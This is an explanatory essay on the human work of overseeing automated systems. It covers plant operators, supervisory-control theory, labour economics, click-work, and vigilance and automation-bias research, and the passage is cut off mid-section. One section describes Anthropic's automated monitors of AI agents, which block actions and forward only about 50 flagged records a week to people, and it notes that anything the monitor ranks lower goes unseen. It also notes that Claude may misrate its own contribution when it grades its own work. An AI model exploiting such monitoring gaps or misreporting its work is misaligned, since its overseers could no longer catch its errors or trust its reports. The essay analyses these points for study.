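# Human oversight labour in automated systems: monitoring, maintenance and handling rare failures

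## What work is left for people when a system is automated?

Oversight labour is the human work of monitoring, maintaining, testing and repairing an automated system. It exists wherever a machine performs a task but people are still responsible for the result, as in chemical plants, airliner cockpits, hospitals, the computer systems behind large websites and, more recently, driverless cars and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, using software tools). Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment interact, have examined this work since the mid-twentieth century. Much of their early evidence comes from process plants, where operators look after equipment that runs day and night.

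One such plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from similar hydrocarbons in a distillation column. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, or the quality of the product suffers. Conventional automatic controllers ran much of the process but could not control this column, because changes in the weather kept disturbing it. So operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 trade article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the new controller.

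In January 2022, reinforcement learning software that had learned by trial and error on a simulator took over the valves. It ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product, and it has been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) announced that operators no longer had to make manual inputs and that their workload and mental stress had fallen. These accounts all come from the companies that sold or bought the system, so they are more useful as a description of the operators' new job than as evidence of trouble-free running.

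Most of that job is monitoring, which means watching the software and the process for signs that something has gone wrong. A person who watches an automated system and may correct or stop it is its supervisor, whatever their job title. If the Yokkaichi operators dislike what they see, they can switch the software off and go back to conventional operation, which for these two valves used to be manual. That would be a takeover, in which a person assumes control of a task the system was performing. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of staff recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. The software was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them.

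Maintenance keeps the system and its equipment fit for use. At Yokkaichi this includes the software. A more stable version went into service in April 2022, after a plant shutdown for repairs, and staff are still refining it. People also do a good deal of physical work around any such controller. A plant operator interviewed by Roadtrip Nation, a careers organisation, starts a shift by taking over from the previous crew, checks which pumps need to be ready for repair, walks round the equipment and collects samples for the laboratory.

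Stress-testing means exposing a system to faults, overload or hostile inputs to find out how it fails. The Yokkaichi engineers ran a milder test, checking the software's actions and safety before it operated any valves and retraining it when its behaviour was hard to explain. A full stress test would also expose it to, for example, a stuck valve or a false level reading.

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, diagnosing and repairing a failure, and learning from it. ENEOS reports no failure of the software, but it kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically block a dangerous action) in service in case the software failed. My Next Move's *Chemical Plant & System Operators*, an American careers listing, includes regulating or shutting down equipment during emergencies among an operator's duties.

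### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why this remaining work is so awkward. The five-page paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It reports no new experiment and argues from other people's studies. It starts from an observation by an earlier group of engineers that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them.

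A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient may try to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge thought their errors could be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. More importantly, the designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator the rest. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit a person or add up to a sensible job, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

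Operators have to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over is harder than the old manual job because their skills have faded from disuse and they have lost track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, the person doing it ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

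Monitoring is harder than it seems, because people cannot keep up effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. The designer therefore has to add an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators log readings does not solve the problem because, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person supervising a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". If engineers can specify the decisions completely, a computer will make them faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. But if the designer brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it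 is unclear why human judgement should determine which decisions to accept.

A supervisor can judge a machine by its results without being able to reproduce its reasoning, provided there is an agreed target and the result shows up soon after the action. At Yokkaichi, staff told Yokogawa that the software sometimes works the valves in ways "that humans would never think of". An operator there cannot assess a valve movement by asking what he would have done, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described, but he can still read the level in the column, and the laboratory can still test the product. Judging by results is slow, because a bad decision has already taken effect by the time the reading moves, and an automatic controller can hold a reading steady while a fault develops. Bainbridge's objection therefore seems strongest where results arrive late or where nobody can measure them.

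As a partial remedy, she suggested that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide using methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also accepted that where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it. The hard cases are systems that have to keep running, such as an aircraft in flight.

Bainbridge cared about what the job was like as well as whether anyone could do it. She knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there to stop them. This is a single anecdote, for which she gave no place, date or reason, and boredom, distrust or pride could explain it. She used it to introduce the point that skill matters to the person who has it. Operators who know they can take over have some security. Without that skill, she wrote, the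 job is "very boring but very responsible", and it gives them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands. They also lose standing among their colleagues, and she observed that workers in this position may insist on high pay as the last mark of a status that the job no longer supports.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* reviewed Shoshana Zuboff's 1980s study of the arrival of computers in paper mills, offices and other firms. Pulp-mill operators who had examined the pulp firsthand now watched a screen. The work was cleaner and safer, but some operators depended on a machine they did not trust, while others came to rely on it completely. But automation does not have to make the job worse. Bainbridge cited a preliminary survey in which operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to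 control, whether they controlled it by hand or through good automatic equipment.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers call the new role supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of an American workshop, defined it as people initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the manager must be involved depends on how capable the staff are. The simplest example in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors.

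The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps, which are to plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience so as to plan better. Supervisors make small adjustments continually while monitoring, but use what they have learned to revise their plans only at long intervals. A later version of the list, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), adds diagnosis as a separate step before intervention. The addition is sensible because an operator can see that a level is wrong without knowing why, and the right response depends on the cause.

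Even within one emergency, people and machines may divide the work. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, extreme abnormalities electronically triggered the main safeguards, including the insertion of rods to stop the reaction. Operators then had to take the follow-up actions, and they managed less threatening failures entirely themselves. Automation was used where the right response was clear and urgent, which left much of the other work to people.

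Tasks can be automated to different degrees. Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) study of remotely controlled underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale that researchers still use. At the first level, the person decides and acts without help. Over the next three, the computer offers a set of options, then a shorter list, then a single recommendation. At the fifth, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to object before going ahead. At the seventh to ninth, it acts first and reports afterwards, with fewer requirements to report at each level. At the tenth, it leaves the person out altogether.

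A system may be highly automatic in one respect and barely automatic in another, and a single number can hide these differences. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A plant alarm, for instance, gathers and analyses readings but leaves the choice of action to the operator. These schemes are more useful for describing systems than for making predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have debated the value of such models, agree with one of their critics that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

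### Approving each action, or watching with the power to intervene

For the supervisor, the biggest change on the scale comes between the fifth and sixth levels. Yokkaichi used both. For six months the software only recommended valve settings, and the operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted. This is often called keeping a human "in the loop". Afterwards the software moved the valves directly, within fixed limits, while the operators watched and could stop it, which is sometimes called being "on the loop".

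If the operator gets distracted, the valves stay where they are when each action needs the operator's approval, but the action goes through when the operator is only watching.

That makes approval sound safer, and it probably is for a new system, but it also takes a lot of work. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the 35-day trial would have needed about 3,360 approvals. A crew that used to make those adjustments by hand could manage that number, but it would save them little work, and they could not keep up with a system that acts every second. People can also approve something without examining it properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many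 tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline answers. The exercise was short and involved few groups, so it provides little evidence of how many errors either approach would catch, but it does suggest that checking everything is a poor way to design the job.

Faas and colleagues also adopted from earlier work four conditions for effective supervision: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over one's own state (not being exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. The phone calls at Yokkaichi show that a supervisor can nominally have the power to intervene and still hesitate. The operators had the technical means to stop the software, but they rang to ask whether they were allowed to.

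### Why dividing up the tasks is not enough

An older approach was meant to avoid these troubles by giving each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, planning the future of air traffic control, drew up 11 statements about what each does better. The group judged that machines were stronger, faster and better at routine work, and that people were better at judgement, improvisation and reasoning from particular cases to general rules. The Fitts list is easy to understand, and engineers have used it for decades. ENEOS followed much the same logic when it left its conventional controllers alone where they worked well and gave the new software the two valves that kept needing attention.

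Bainbridge, following other writers of the time, judged this approach "no longer sufficient". It leaves out how the person and the computer will work together, and how the person will stay skilled and motivated once some of the tasks have gone. She argued that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. Parasuraman and colleagues made the more general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes was tedious, but it also meant that somebody at Yokkaichi attended closely to the column 96 times a day. An engineer working from the list could easily overlook that attention.

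Monitoring is the clearest case, since automation largely creates the task and people are bad at it. A 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues urged great caution about assuming that people could successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down. Later designers made that assumption anyway. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

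## Why does automation create work for people, and will that work last?

When software took over the two valves at Yokkaichi, the operators stopped adjusting them and started checking what the software did. Economists analyse changes like this with the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that employers assign to workers or to capital (here, machines and software). Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used the model in *Automation and New Tasks* to explain why American employment growth had slowed.

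In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, automation has a displacement effect because it moves tasks from workers to machines. This always lowers labour's share of the value a firm adds, and it may lower demand for workers even though the firm becomes more productive. But higher productivity also makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks machines can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

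In the simplest version of the model, every task counts equally and labour's share of income is the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 tasks out of 100. If machines take over 10 of them, labour's share falls from 60% to 50%. If firms then replace five obsolete machine tasks with five new tasks for people, labour's share recovers to 55%. That is still a smaller share than workers started with, but they earn more in total if output has grown by more than about 9%.

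The model does not guarantee this recovery. Acemoglu and Restrepo's breakdown of US industry data suggests that, in the three decades before their study, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly than before.

### New work since 1940

The list of human tasks grows over time, so automation does not necessarily confine people to an ever smaller part of it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) collected eight decades of new job titles, linked them to American census records and patents, and found that most people now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

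Some of the new titles describe oversight labour, such as wind turbine technician or controller of remotely piloted vehicles. Others, such as sommelier, have nothing to do with watching machines. Similarly, after cash machines took over most routine cash handling, more bank staff moved into selling cards, loans and mortgages (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024) rather than supervising the machines.

Autor and colleagues also used the patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that make its output more valuable. New work followed rising demand and inventions that made output more valuable, while automating inventions slowed it. Automating inventions have also reduced the demand for labour more over the past four decades, while the benefit from the other kind has not grown. The long history of new jobs is therefore rather weak evidence that automating a particular task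 will create work for the people who used to do it. For oversight labour, the better argument is about what happens to the parts of a job that people still do.

### The value of the last human step

The economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model in 1993, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A product goes through a series of steps, and one bad step can ruin it. Output therefore depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, not added up:

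output = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

Here each q is the chance that a step goes right, and the product has ten steps. Suppose a good item sells for $100 and a faulty one is worthless. If people do every step and get each one right 90% of the time, only about 35% of items are good. Now suppose machines do nine of the steps and get each one right 99% of the time, while a person does the tenth and still gets it right 90% of the time.

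| | People do all ten steps | Machines do nine |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per item | $34.87 | $82.22 |
| Gain if the person on step ten improves from 90% to 95% | $1.94 | $4.57 |
| Loss if the person on step ten slips from 90% to 80% | $3.87 | $9.14 |

The same improvement in the person's work is now more than twice as valuable, because fewer of the items that reach step ten are already spoiled. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's general conclusion that making some steps more reliable or cheaper "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

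That is a good reason to employ careful people at the last step, but it doesn't mean they will be well paid or numerous. If many people can do the step, competition may hold down the wage. The multiplication also gives the employer more reason than before to look for a better machine to replace them, because one that did the tenth step at 95% would now bring in an extra $4.57 per item. But as long as the best available machine manages only 80%, using it would cost $9.14 per item in lost sales, so the person's job is safe unless their wage per item is higher than that.

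Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's time. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among tasks, so when machines take over some tasks, the rest get more attention. In the ten-step example, someone who had six minutes for each step could spend the whole hour on the last one. If that raised its quality to 98%, revenue would reach about $89.50 per item. But the employer might instead have the same person process ten items an hour at the old quality and, unless sales grew tenfold, employ fewer people. The bottleneck would be equally valuable in either case, but the number of jobs would be very different.

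Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They also criticise the popular indices that estimate a job's risk by adding up the tasks AI could do, because these overstate job losses where the tasks depend on each other. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took the paper as another sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That inference seems to rely heavily on automation staying partial. The result depends on people keeping some steps, and the model cannot predict how long they will.

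In a different model, people can lose steps that they still do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) also starts from a sequence of dependent steps, but it lets firms hand AI several neighbouring steps as a "chain". Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a job well and a person does the second slightly better. Bringing in the person means explaining the work so far, waiting, and passing the result back. If the interruption costs more than the AI's extra mistakes, the firm saves money by letting AI do all three steps.

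Demirer and colleagues found that existing patterns of AI use fit this prediction, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the ones next to it. Some of this pattern could arise because neighbouring steps resemble each other. The argument still matters for supervision, because a person who approves an AI system's actions one at a time interrupts the chain in this way. A firm that considered only its costs would have reason to move the approval to the end of the chain or drop it.

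### Ghost work and heteromation

Economists mostly ask how much human work will remain, while some social scientists have been more interested in who does it and why customers rarely see these workers.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri spent five years studying people in the United States and India who do small paid tasks through online platforms. They called this labour "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that name. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and the company's software cannot match a required selfie to the photo on file. It sends both pictures to a worker in India, who decides within moments whether they show the same man. That decision determines whether the driver gets his next passenger, but he does not learn that anyone was involved.

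Gray and Suri argue that this work will keep coming back. Once software can match a person's face with and without a beard, engineers will try something harder, and people will have to do the parts that the software can't. Each advance creates temporary human tasks and destroys older ones. Their argument fits the history of the industry well, but it generalises from past cases and cannot show that there will always be parts that need people. Even if the work continues, a particular worker may not keep it, because the next task may go to someone with different skills in another country.

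Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined "heteromation" in 2014 for systems that leave essential tasks to people and let a company collect most of the value. The term covers both paid piecework and unpaid work by customers and users, such as writing the reviews and posts that make a website worth visiting. Ekbia and Nardi disagree with the view that people do this work only because engineers haven't yet automated it. If people will do a task cheaply or for free, a company has little reason to automate it, and the arrangement can last as long as it is profitable.

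The pay can be very low. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues published an analysis of 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. Counting unpaid time, such as searching for tasks, the median worker made about $2 an hour, and only 4% made more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that data labellers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for tagging violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for it.

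Pay now varies widely with the worker's location and expertise. The *Guardian* reported in 2025 that Americans rating the answers of Google's AI through a contractor started at $16 an hour, and that many complained of tight deadlines. In the same year Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, said it paid an average of more than $85 an hour. That is the company's own figure, and hourly rates don't show how many hours contractors get. As AI systems get better at ordinary questions, their developers need people who can find mistakes in difficult ones, which is roughly what one would expect from Gray and Suri's argument.

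For content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, psychological harm may matter more than pay. A psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya, according to court documents that the *Guardian* reported in 2024. All of them were suing Facebook's owner and its contractor, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators generally. Facebook had also agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar case in the United States. Moderators review the posts that automatic filters could not classify, and better filters may leave them with fewer posts that are no less distressing.

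### What 58 companies reported

More recent evidence comes from offices. For *Working with AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use its model, Claude. The businesses included law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) that the researchers chose the companies for their variety, so the results don't describe the economy as a whole. Anthropic was also asking its own customers about its own product.

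Only two of the companies had eliminated jobs outright because of automation, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But two-thirds were hiring less, and nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. People who already worked out of sight were among the first to lose work, including more than 100 overseas contractors who worked on data and software for one financial company.

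The interviews contain several examples of AI creating oversight labour, and of companies deciding they didn't want it. The operations director of a large law firm considered using AI to build a tool for tracking job applicants, but dropped the idea because somebody would have had to maintain it and ready-made software cost only $30 to $100 a month. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product into ten languages, but abandoned the plan because it had no staff who could help customers in those languages. In other cases, the extra work fell to colleagues. Heavy users of Claude sent their IT department seven pages of AI-written instructions, and at another company the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

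One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double the speed of its human reviewers and cut the following year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers could now finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers had trouble persuading anyone to accept twice the workload and considered handing out gift cards. Huxiu presents this as a motivation problem, but the slower reviewers may have needed that time to read the documents, and a count of completed reviews can't show whether a reviewer is slow or careful.

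Interviewees thought most highly of AI where their company had also reorganised people's jobs. Some firms had moved staff to the bottlenecks, which Faisal lists as code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. A project manager at a construction company used to ring every site each morning to compile progress reports. AI agents now do that, and the manager spends the time talking to clients. This looks like the O-ring argument in practice. But *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) takes a headline from the study that ends "that AI can't yet accomplish", and the word "yet" makes it unclear how long any of these moves will last.

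### Will supervision remain human work?

The law may require human oversight, which is one reason to expect the work to last. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, lists rules protecting the work of lawyers and judges as a possible bottleneck to add in future versions. Employers may also want someone to answer for mistakes, even where no rule requires it. However, liability does more to ensure that someone is responsible than to preserve the number of jobs. If one lawyer is allowed to sign 50 AI-drafted contracts a day, a firm can meet the requirement with far fewer lawyers than it needed when lawyers wrote the contracts.

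A second reason is tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down. A chief technology officer in the 58-company study called Claude a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends on taste. Engineers at Anthropic also reported knowing things about their teams' code that Claude did not (Anthropic, 2025). But companies are trying to extract this knowledge. Replacing an expert often requires that expert to write the prompts and judge the results, and one interviewee compared cooperating to building their own coffin.

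Tacit knowledge may also become scarcer. A law firm in the study no longer needed junior lawyers to write certain first drafts, which raised the question of how they would learn to recognise a good one. Its junior and senior lawyers now revise the AI's drafts together. That may well work, but nobody will know for years whether lawyers trained this way can catch the mistakes their seniors catch.

The counterargument is that AI systems can do the supervising too. For example, code review was one of the bottleneck jobs to which companies were moving staff, but the site that published Faisal's summary also reported the launch of Claude Ship, an Anthropic product that lets AI agents review, fix and approve code changes.

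Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy, which none of the work had reached. At level 4, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), the AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise.

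Those figures can support either side. Claude's share of the work rose very quickly, but on this scale a person becomes a supervisor when their task reaches level 4. As long as tasks stop at that level, more AI work means more work to supervise. However, AI did much of the checking in the measurement itself. Anthropic's staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own contribution, the second copy may well share the error.

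Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows more directly how little of the supervision people need to do. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at a time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. An automatic monitor screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month. A second system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further review. Ifeng reports that only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

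At half an hour per record, reading all 100,000 would take about 1,250 full-time staff. The 50 that people do receive would take 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Engineers also supervise their own agents, so this is far from all the human oversight at the company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had become the limit on what the agents produce. *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts how outside researchers have questioned that study's motives and framing. But when human attention is that scarce, a company has a strong reason to let software decide which work people should look at.

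The amount of oversight labour depends on how much work machines do, what fraction of it people examine and how long each examination takes. The amount of work machines do is growing fast, which is why supervising AI looks like a secure occupation at the moment. If AI monitors reduce the fraction people examine just as fast, the number of jobs will stay the same, but workers will see a shrinking share of what the machines do. They will also depend on the monitors to choose the right records. If a monitor selects 50 records for review, for example, nobody will see a serious problem that it ranks fifty-first.

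## Why do people miss rare faults?

Psychologists have found at least four reasons why a supervisor can look straight at a fault and still not report it. People get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. Rarity itself also makes signals easier to miss, even at the start of a shift. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually worked. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. These often occur together at work, but they need different remedies. For example, a rest may help someone who has watched a screen all morning, but it won't help a doctor who believes a system's wrong diagnosis.

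### Watching for a long time

British airborne radar observers in the Second World War spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

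Mackworth devised a very dull task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its roughly 1,200 movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

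Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A break after the first half hour fully restored accuracy. In later experiments with other tasks, accuracy usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

The 10% fall is in addition to the many signals that people in these experiments miss from the beginning. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. Participants detected between about 67% and 85% of the signals at the start, and by the end two of the three groups detected only slightly more than half.

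Warning people to concentrate did little good. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and to expect more signals then, but their performance did not change. Another group, who also had to listen for a telephone call, did worse overall but improved sharply when the call came with a message urging them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the message. In a 1958 experiment described in the review, stopping for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance.

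### Seeing less or reporting less

If someone reports fewer faults, they may have become worse at telling a fault from a normal reading. Or they may notice as much as before but want to be surer before they speak up. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a fault that isn't there is a false alarm. Everyone has a threshold for how suspicious something must look before they report it, and lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. A measure of how well someone can tell faults from normal readings therefore has to use both rates:

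d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here d′ is the person's sensitivity, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a supervisor begins a shift by reporting 80% of faults and raising a false alarm on 10% of normal readings, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. An hour later, the supervisor reports only 60% of faults. If false alarms have fallen to 3%, d′ is still about 2.1 and only the supervisor's threshold for reporting a fault has changed. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has dropped to about 1.5, and the supervisor has become worse at recognising faults.

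Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people detect fewer signals late in a long watch because they become less sensitive to them or because they set a stricter threshold for reporting them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter threshold and no loss of sensitivity, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Swets reviewed the literature in 1977 and concluded that the stricter threshold was the consistent result and often explained the whole decline. In 1995, however, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority.

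The 2025 review questions this conclusion. People in these experiments often raise so few false alarms that d′ is hard to estimate, and some of them may have stopped looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. In the calculation, this looks like a mixture of a stricter threshold and lower sensitivity. The distinction matters because a clearer display won't help a person who isn't looking at it.

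Few jobs give people as little to do as the clock test, and the evidence from more complicated tasks is mixed. The National Academies' chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. But when Jerison asked people to watch three displays, their performance fell from the first signal. Practice may explain some of the difference. When Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, their performance held steady for the whole session.

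European rules require airport screeners to stop looking at X-ray images after 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial in which screeners at an international airport could continue for up to an hour. Their hit rate stayed stable at low and average workloads. When the queue was heavy, they sped up and missed more as time went on. Bainbridge applied her half-hour limit to sources of information "on which very little happens", and extending it to every monitoring job would be a mistake.

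### Looking for something rare

The clock test combines a long watch with a rare signal, so it cannot show how much rarity alone contributes to missed signals. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and tended to stop searching sooner.

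Some of these misses may be keypress errors. In a later experiment, observers who could go back and correct their last response caught their mistakes, which suggests that they had got into a rhythm of answering "no" and sometimes pressed the key too soon. A baggage screener has the same opportunity only if the bag can still be called back.

People are also more likely to miss a fault when that particular kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Thirty of these appeared in less than 0.15% of searches, and players spotted them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compared this to mammography. About 0.5% to 1% of screening examinations show cancer,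 but any one sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than that. A supervisor who deals with common faults every day may still overlook an unfamiliar one.

Rarity has a similar effect on professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added known cases to a hospital's ordinary breast screening. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers estimated that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also cites a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, but this figure comes from a news report about undercover tests of American checkpoints. Those tests covered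 passenger searches as well as X-ray images, so they are weak evidence about rarity.

To some extent, it is sensible to demand stronger evidence of something rare. According to signal detection theory, a person should report a fault when the reading is more typical of a fault than of normal running by at least this factor:

[(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

where p is the proportion of cases that are faulty. If 1% are faulty and both mistakes cost the same, the factor is 99, so the supervisor should ignore all but the clearest signs. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the factor falls to 1, and the supervisor should report anything that looks more like a fault than not. People seem to adjust readily to how often a fault turns up but much less to what it would cost to miss it. Mackworth's participants certainly did not respond to being told about the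 danger zone.

### Checking a system that usually works

Most supervisors share monitoring with a machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reproduced this arrangement in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

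For some participants, the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a routine that was constantly poor, so excessive faith in a good machine can't be the whole explanation. Participants with a constant routine may have formed an opinion of it early and stopped revising it, whereas those whose routine kept changing had a reason to keep checking.

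In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. The complacency therefore seems to have come from competition between tasks, as people gave their attention to the fuel and the tracking, which obviously needed it. That is reasonable most of the time and causes harm only when the routine misses something. But it means a manager who gives a supervisor extra work because the system is running well creates the conditions for complacency. Supervisors can also distract themselves, as the safety driver of an Uber test vehicle did by looking at a phone before a fatal crash in 2018.

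### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can affect someone who is paying full attention. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

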